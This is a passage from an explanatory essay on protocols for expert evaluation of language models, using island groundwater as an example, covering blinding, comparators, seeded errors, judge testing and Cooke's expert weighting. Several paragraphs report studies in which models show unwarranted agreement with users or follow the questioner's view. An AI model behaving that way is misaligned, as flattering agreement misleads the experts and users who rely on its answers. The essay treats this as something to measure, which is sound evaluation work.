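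Models are much easier than people to examine repeatedly. A person learns from the first examination, and the examiner has to allow for that in the second. In the medical review, practice over repeated assessments raised pass rates from 75% to 100%. A model starts each new chat with no memory of earlier ones, unless the product keeps notes, so four hydrologists can each give it the same case without affecting one another's results. One of them can also measure how much a hint helps by asking a question with the hint in some chats and without it in others, which an examiner can't do with a single student.

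A hundred new chats with the same model still examine only one candidate, so the hydrologist also needs different cases. The result applies only to the version examined. A doctor who passes an oral examination usually keeps most of that knowledge for years, but a developer can replace the model behind a product overnight, and the hydrologist would then have to examine the new one.

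## Protocols for trustworthy expert judgement

A hydrologist who has to examine every new version of a model needs a procedure that other people can repeat and that a model would fail if it didn't understand groundwater. Meeting both requirements takes more than one precaution.

*Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues, 2026) came close to a full procedure, with specialists in every role. The study tested whether training in simulated consultations had made a model better at a first psychiatric interview. Thirty-two psychiatrists played patients in 60 scripted cases. Each psychiatrist played their cases twice, at least 48 hours apart, once with the trained model and once with the model before this training. Fifteen other psychiatrists scored the transcripts without knowing which model had produced them. The trained model scored higher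 in 46 of the 60 cases, a result that would almost never occur by chance.

The psychiatrists judged how well the models conducted an interview, which is narrower than understanding psychiatry. Only one judge scored each transcript, so the study can't show whether a second judge would have agreed. The trained model's conversations had a median of 60 turns, compared with 8 for the other model, so judges could easily have noticed that there were two kinds of transcript.

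A fuller procedure has nine steps. In the table, "argued" means that a step is supported by reasoning about a known fault, not by a comparison of verdicts with and without the step.

| Step | Fault it addresses | Who the benefit has been shown with |
|---|---|---|
| Write down the criteria first | The judge adjusts the standard to fit the answers | Experts examining people |
| Recruit experts with opposed expectations | All the judges share a hope or a prejudice | Argued |
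| Separate the questioner from the judge | The judge credits the model with the questioner's ideas | Argued |
| Include comparators | Nobody knows how often a weak source would impress | Experts judging an early program |
| Restart, and ask from both sides | The model follows the questioner's view | Simulated users |
| Edit transcripts to a common style | Tone and layout sway the verdict | Argued |
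| Seed errors | Nobody knows what the judges miss | Experts estimating quantities |
| Take individual scores before discussion | One persuasive judge misleads the rest | Argued |
| Publish every transcript | Readers see only the striking ones | Argued |

### Criteria and checklists

Before anyone opens a chat, the hydrologist writes down which answers would count for or against understanding. Lemoine instead settled on a standard with LaMDA during the interview. The evidence for fixing standards comes from medical examiners whose agreement rose after standardisation, but they were examining people, not models.

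The document should also state the limits of what a success would prove. *No Support Beyond Reach* (2026), which concerns tests of theories of consciousness, recommends listing every possible outcome and, for each one, what it would count against and what the theory's supporters have agreed to change. A hydrologist could write that correct answers about 20 islands would support the claim that the model understands fresh water under islands, but would not show whether it understands rivers.

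*EXPERTLONGBENCH* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2025) shows how to turn a general impression into items that someone can check. It contains 11 tasks from nine fields, including law, medicine and materials science, each with a marking scheme that experts wrote or checked. The scheme for summaries of legal cases had 26 items, such as the cause of action and the remedy sought. One language model extracted what each summary said about each item, and another compared the extracted information with an expert's summary. Writing the legal scheme took more than ten hours of experts' time.

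The results show why checking which topics an answer covers isn't enough. The models wrote something relevant for over 67% of the items, but the best scored only 26.8 out of 100 when the content had to match the expert's. These scores are out of date, but a current model could still cover every expected topic and get several wrong, and a judge who checked only coverage would rate it far too highly.

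For the coral island whose well has turned salty, a checklist might include whether the model attributed the salt to the fall in the water table, used the ratio of forty, calculated a rise of eight metres and suggested shallower wells. Each item needs two marks, one for whether it is right and one for whether the model produced it unprompted. A model that reaches eight metres only after the hydrologist mentions the density of fresh water gets the first mark but not the second.

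### Experts who expect different results

In *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) tested two rival theories with the help of each theory's supporters. The supporters and neutral researchers agreed on predictions that differed between the theories, and on which results would count as passing or failing. The neutral researchers then recorded and analysed brain activity in 256 people, while the supporters did not handle the data.

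The two sides had agreed on the test, but they still did not agree about the outcome. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* reports that neither theory's central prediction fully held up, that the researchers declined to give a verdict, and that supporters of one theory published their own reading of the data.

A panel judging a model could include equal numbers of hydrologists who expect it to do well and who expect it to do badly. Scores should be reported for each group as well as for the whole panel, because a large gap between the groups would mean that the verdict depends on which experts are chosen. If the cases include a disputed question, such as where the salt in the wells comes from, the panel also needs hydrologists from both sides of that dispute. Schmidgall and colleagues instead tried to avoid strong expectations by excluding judges who had published on AI in psychiatry in the previous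 two years. Neither study tested whether its choice of experts made the conclusions more accurate.

Some disagreements between experts would remain after any test. Two hydrologists might agree about every answer and still dispute whether a model that solves the cases but explains them badly understands groundwater. *Theoretical adversarial collaboration* (McQueen and Müller, 2026) offers a procedure for disputes that no experiment can decide. The opponents agree beforehand what would count as progress, such as a new argument that meets the objection or an admission that the theory needs revising, and they have a publishable result only if they make that progress.

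### Holding the conversations

The person who questions the model shouldn't also give the verdict. The model may have agreed with the questioner for two hours, which could sway their judgement, and questioners rarely notice the hints they give, as the horse Clever Hans showed. The argument is strong, but there is little direct evidence that separating the roles changes verdicts. In Schmidgall and colleagues' study, the psychiatrists who had played the patients also rated the models. They rated different items from the other raters but also preferred the trained model.

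The evidence for comparators is better. About half of Colby's psychiatrists mistook PARRY for the patient, but a version that replied at random did just as well, which made the result less impressive. A panel judging a model needs to compare it with at least one source that lacks understanding and one that has it, all working on the same cases. Schmidgall and colleagues gave their two models identical instructions, so that only the training differed.

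Each conversation should start in a new chat, with any stored notes about the user switched off. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) sent 14 models messages designed to draw out unwarranted agreement. Placing a matching profile of the user just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. A long, impersonal analytical text lowered agreement slightly, so the extra length did not cause the increase. Bhattacharjee and colleagues counted agreement as a fault only when the message needed correcting or qualifying, and judges should do the same.

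When a question has two disputed answers, such as seawater and brine, the organiser can run some chats in which the questioner favours one and others in which the questioner favours the other. Suppose the model chooses seawater in 9 of 10 chats when the questioner favours seawater, but in only 2 of 10 when the questioner favours brine. Its answer mostly follows the questioner's. If it chose seawater in 8 of the first 10 and 7 of the second, its answer would seem largely independent of the questioner's, although it could still be wrong. Experiments with simulated users have found that many models follow the user's opinion, but these experiments did not test whether reading both sets of chats improves a specialist's verdict.

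### Preparing and scoring the transcripts

Someone who isn't a judge then edits the transcripts to a common style. Schmidgall and colleagues standardised the punctuation, line breaks and headings. An editor could also cut greetings and compliments but leave every claim, number and expression of doubt unchanged. Style can sway readers, including Armstrong's management professors, but that doesn't show that editing removes the effect.

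The editor also removes any label that reveals the source. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) suggests that asking judges to ignore a label may not work. In its experiment, language models acting as judges preferred texts labelled as human-written to texts labelled as model-written, and preferred both to texts of unknown origin. Their explanations almost never mentioned the label. People may be more aware of what influences them, but hiding the label is safer than relying on that.

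Judges should submit their scores before they discuss the transcripts, so that one persuasive judge can't mislead the rest. They can still discuss what the questions and marks mean. In *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices*, experts clarified the questions as a group, then gave their estimates confidentially to a facilitator. Schmidgall's judges scored five practice transcripts alone before a 90-minute meeting about the marking scheme.

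Finally, the organiser publishes every transcript, with the original beside the edited version. Readers can then see how typical the best conversation was and who introduced each idea. An organiser who wants to reuse the cases could instead give all the transcripts to an independent archive and publish them when the cases are no longer needed.

### Testing the judges

A panel could follow all these steps and still be unable to tell good hydrology from bad. The organiser can test for this by giving the judges material with known faults.

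*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a demanding test of this kind for language models that act as judges. Each item is a pair of conversations based on the same document. One conversation has a single flaw in a single turn, while the other handles the same difficulty well. For example, the user in both might ask something the document doesn't answer, and one assistant admits this while the other makes up an answer. A judge gets credit only if it identifies the better conversation, the flawed turn and the type of flaw.

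A judge who prefers the right conversation merely because it sounds more confident will usually fail this test. Guessing rarely works either. RankJudge has seven types of flaw, so if the conversations had six turns, a guess would be completely right with probability

1/2 × 1/6 × 1/7 = 1/84

or about 1%. Guessing only the better conversation would succeed half the time.

The test could work with hydrologists, but RankJudge has so far tested only models as judges. The flaws it plants include evasion, self-contradiction and forgotten instructions, but it has no separate type for plain factual errors, which specialists most need to catch. A groundwater version could include a turn that wrongly applies the ocean's ratio of forty to a salt lake. A second specialist should check the planted flaws. Tang and colleagues read 120 of the RankJudge pairs and rejected 17 as ambiguous or wrongly labelled.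 The judges shouldn't write the flaws, since GPT-5.5 ranked second on pairs it had generated but seventh on pairs generated by Claude Opus 4.7.

Planted errors also help estimate how many real errors the judges miss. If judges catch 14 of 20 planted errors (70%) and report 21 real errors in a model's transcripts, the true number is probably nearer 30 (21 / 0.7). This assumes that real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones.

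A quicker test asks each judge to pick the stronger of two sources when the organiser already knows which is stronger. The chance of getting at least k of n pairs right by guessing is

[C(n, k) + C(n, k + 1) + … + C(n, n)] / 2ⁿ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k pairs out of n. For 8 out of 10, this gives (45 + 10 + 1) / 1,024, or about 5%. For 16 out of 20, it gives 6,196 / 1,048,576, or about 0.6%. Both results are 80% correct, but the first could be luck and the second very probably isn't.

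A larger panel is more likely to include someone who scores well by luck. If 12 judges all guess, there is a 49% chance that at least one of them gets 8 or more out of 10, and a 7% chance that at least one gets 16 or more out of 20. But a strict pass mark also excludes some good judges. Someone who is right 80% of the time in the long run has only a 63% chance of reaching 16 out of 20. The organiser could give more weight to the judges who do better instead of dismissing everyone below a pass mark.

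### Cooke's method of weighting experts

Roger Cooke's method, explained in detail in *Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018), bases each expert's weight on their answers to "seed" questions. These questions come from the expert's own field, and the organisers know the answers or will soon learn them, but the experts don't. For each quantity, experts give a low, a middle and a high value, which they should think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance, respectively, of falling below.

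If an expert's ranges are sound, about nine true values in ten will fall between the low and high values. Suppose that three out of ten fall outside. Sound ranges would produce three or more misses 7% of the time, four or more 1% of the time, and five or more only 0.2% of the time. Cooke's accuracy score is a probability of this kind, but it also takes account of how many true values fall on each side of the middle value. The weight is then

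weight ∝ accuracy score × information score

for experts whose accuracy score reaches a cut-off, and zero for the rest. Narrower ranges earn a higher information score. An expert who says that a model will solve between 0 and 20 out of 20 problems is certain to be right but has said nothing useful.

The method requires numbers, so experts would have to express their verdict on a model as a prediction. After reading a transcript, each hydrologist could predict how many of 20 new groundwater problems the model will solve. For the seed questions, the hydrologists would make the same kind of prediction about older models whose results the organiser already has.

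Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 studies with about 320 experts, of whom only 87 had an accuracy score above 0.05. Weighting experts by their performance worked better than weighting them equally in 26 of the studies, when researchers tested both methods on seed questions that they hadn't used to set the weights. Reputation seems to be a poor substitute for measured performance, since Colson and Cooke describe a review of six panels in which experts' ratings of one another matched experience and publications, but not performance.

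The held-out questions matter because the method's early results overstated its advantage. It beat equal weights in 44 of 45 studies, but *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that those comparisons used the same questions and the same score to set the weights and to evaluate them. Most of the 33 studies also used only ten seed questions. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites an argument by Bolger and Rowe that ten is too few to show whether an expert's ranges are sound.

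Cooke's score treats the seed questions as independent. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, shows that it can fail good experts when the questions are related. This problem could be severe for predictions about models. If this year's models are all better than hydrologists expected, the true values will all fall near the top of the hydrologists' ranges, and a test with twenty seed questions will count one understandable mistake twenty times. In Calleo's simulations, up to 68% of experts with sound ranges failed a test that only 5% should have failed. In three real studies, 18 to 21 seed questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. Using models from different years and developers should reduce the problem.

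Weighting matters most when the judges differ widely in ability. In *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, Zheng and Zhang (2026) adapted Cooke's approach to panels of language models answering exam questions. Weighting changed accuracy by about two points or less in a panel of three similar models. In a mixed panel of seven, it raised accuracy on the harder exam from 83.8% with equal weights to 87.8%. The best single model scored 88.0%, so using that model alone would have worked just as well on that exam.

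### A complete design

Suppose an organiser wants to know whether a new model understands groundwater under islands and coasts. The organiser chooses 20 cases and three sources of replies: the new model, a weaker model that has already failed unfamiliar cases of this kind, and human hydrologists, who type in the same chat window. The software delays the models' replies so that speed doesn't reveal which sources are models.

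| Task | Hydrologists | Work for each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the checklists | 2 | 10 cases, 2 hours each | 40 |
| Question the sources | 5 | 12 conversations, 30 minutes each | 30 |
| Reply as human comparators | 5 | 4 conversations, 30 minutes each | 10 |
| Judge | 12 | 20 test pairs at 10 minutes, 20 transcripts at 20 minutes | 120 |

Each questioner discusses each of four cases with all three sources, in random order and on different days, which produces 60 transcripts. In every conversation, the questioner makes one false remark that the organiser wrote beforehand, and the checklist includes whether the source objected. For disputed cases, the organiser also runs ten short chats from each side and records the model's conclusions.

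Six of the judges expect the new model to do well and six expect it to do badly. For each case, the organiser divides them into three groups of four, two from each camp, and gives each group one of the three transcripts, so no judge compares two versions of the same conversation. The judges mark the checklist, say whether the source understands the case, and only then guess whether it was a person or a model. Four judges per transcript is a modest number compared with *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), in which 8 to 10 counselling experts rated each transcript.

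The organiser wrote down beforehand that the new model must outscore the weaker one in at least 16 of the 20 cases. Suppose it does so in 17. If the two models were equally good, the new one would outscore the other in 17 or more cases about 0.1% of the time.

Suppose the new model also outscores the human hydrologists in 11 of the 20 cases. That wouldn't establish that they are equal, because the 95% interval for the model's share of wins runs from about 32% to 77%. The model could be clearly worse than the hydrologists or clearly better. Narrowing that interval to about ten points on either side would take nearly a hundred cases.

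The comparators also help estimate how often a source without understanding would impress an expert, which the lone hydrologist couldn't guess. If at least three of the four judges say "understands" for 16 of the 20 human transcripts and for 5 of the weaker model's 20, a favourable verdict from the panel multiplies the odds of understanding by 80% / 25%, or 3.2. This assumes that the human hydrologists understood their cases and that other models without understanding would do about as well as this one. Adding a second weak model from another developer would help test the second assumption.

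### Time, editing and recognisable voices

The design takes 200 hours of hydrologists' time, a hundred times as long as the conversation it replaces. That is too long for choosing a chatbot, but perhaps not for deciding whether a water authority should rely on one. Using language models as judges would save time, but *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* found them unreliable compared with expert judgement of long dialogues. A hydrologist with one free afternoon can still write the criteria first, put the same cases to a weaker model in new chats and ask a colleague to mark the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

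Editing can remove real evidence of understanding. Asking for a chloride reading before answering shows good judgement, but an editor who wants a uniformly confident tone might cut that request. The order of an explanation can matter too, since working from the densities to the ratio shows more understanding than listing the same facts at random. A second hydrologist should therefore compare each edited transcript with the original. The organiser could also give some judges the originals. If the new model's lead is smaller with the edited transcripts, either its style had been helping it or the editor removed evidence of understanding, and the checklist marks should help the organiser tell which.

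Blinding often fails because regular users can recognise a model's style. The judges' guesses about who wrote each transcript show how often this happens. If they guess well, the organiser can check whether the enthusiasts and sceptics differ most on the transcripts they recognised, and rely more on items such as the eight-metre rise, which is correct whoever wrote it. A correct guess doesn't prove bias, though, because the judge may have identified the model from an error that no hydrologist would make, and that error should count against the model.

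### Free conversation first, then a controlled test

The best argument for open conversation is that it can reveal things a fixed checklist would miss because its author didn't expect them. An organiser can keep the benefits of both by using open conversation to propose claims about the model and a controlled test to check them.

In the first stage, hydrologists talk with the model however they like. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) reports that experts left to test a model in their own way paid close attention to numbers, tables and figures, and that some reconsidered an answer after realising that their own wording might have shaped it. At the end of the stage, the hydrologists rewrite their impressions as claims specific enough to be proved false. For example, they might replace "It has a feel for aquifers" with "it recognises when a layer of clay does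 not confine the aquifer below".

For the second stage, the organiser writes 20 new cases with clay above the sand, ten confined and ten not, and puts them to the model in new chats. The comparators answer the same cases, and the judges don't know what the claim is. The conversations that led to the claim can't also count as evidence for it. Ferrante and colleagues similarly used a third of their participants to refine the analysis and the other two-thirds for the final test.

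The organiser also has to report how many claims went into the second stage. If hydrologists propose 30 claims and all are false, a test that passes 5% of false claims will pass one or two on average. Requiring claims to pass a second test with fresh cases would reduce the chance of a false claim passing both to about 0.25%. When a claim fails, the hydrologist can reread the original conversation to see why it seemed true, and may discover that they made the remark about the clay themselves.
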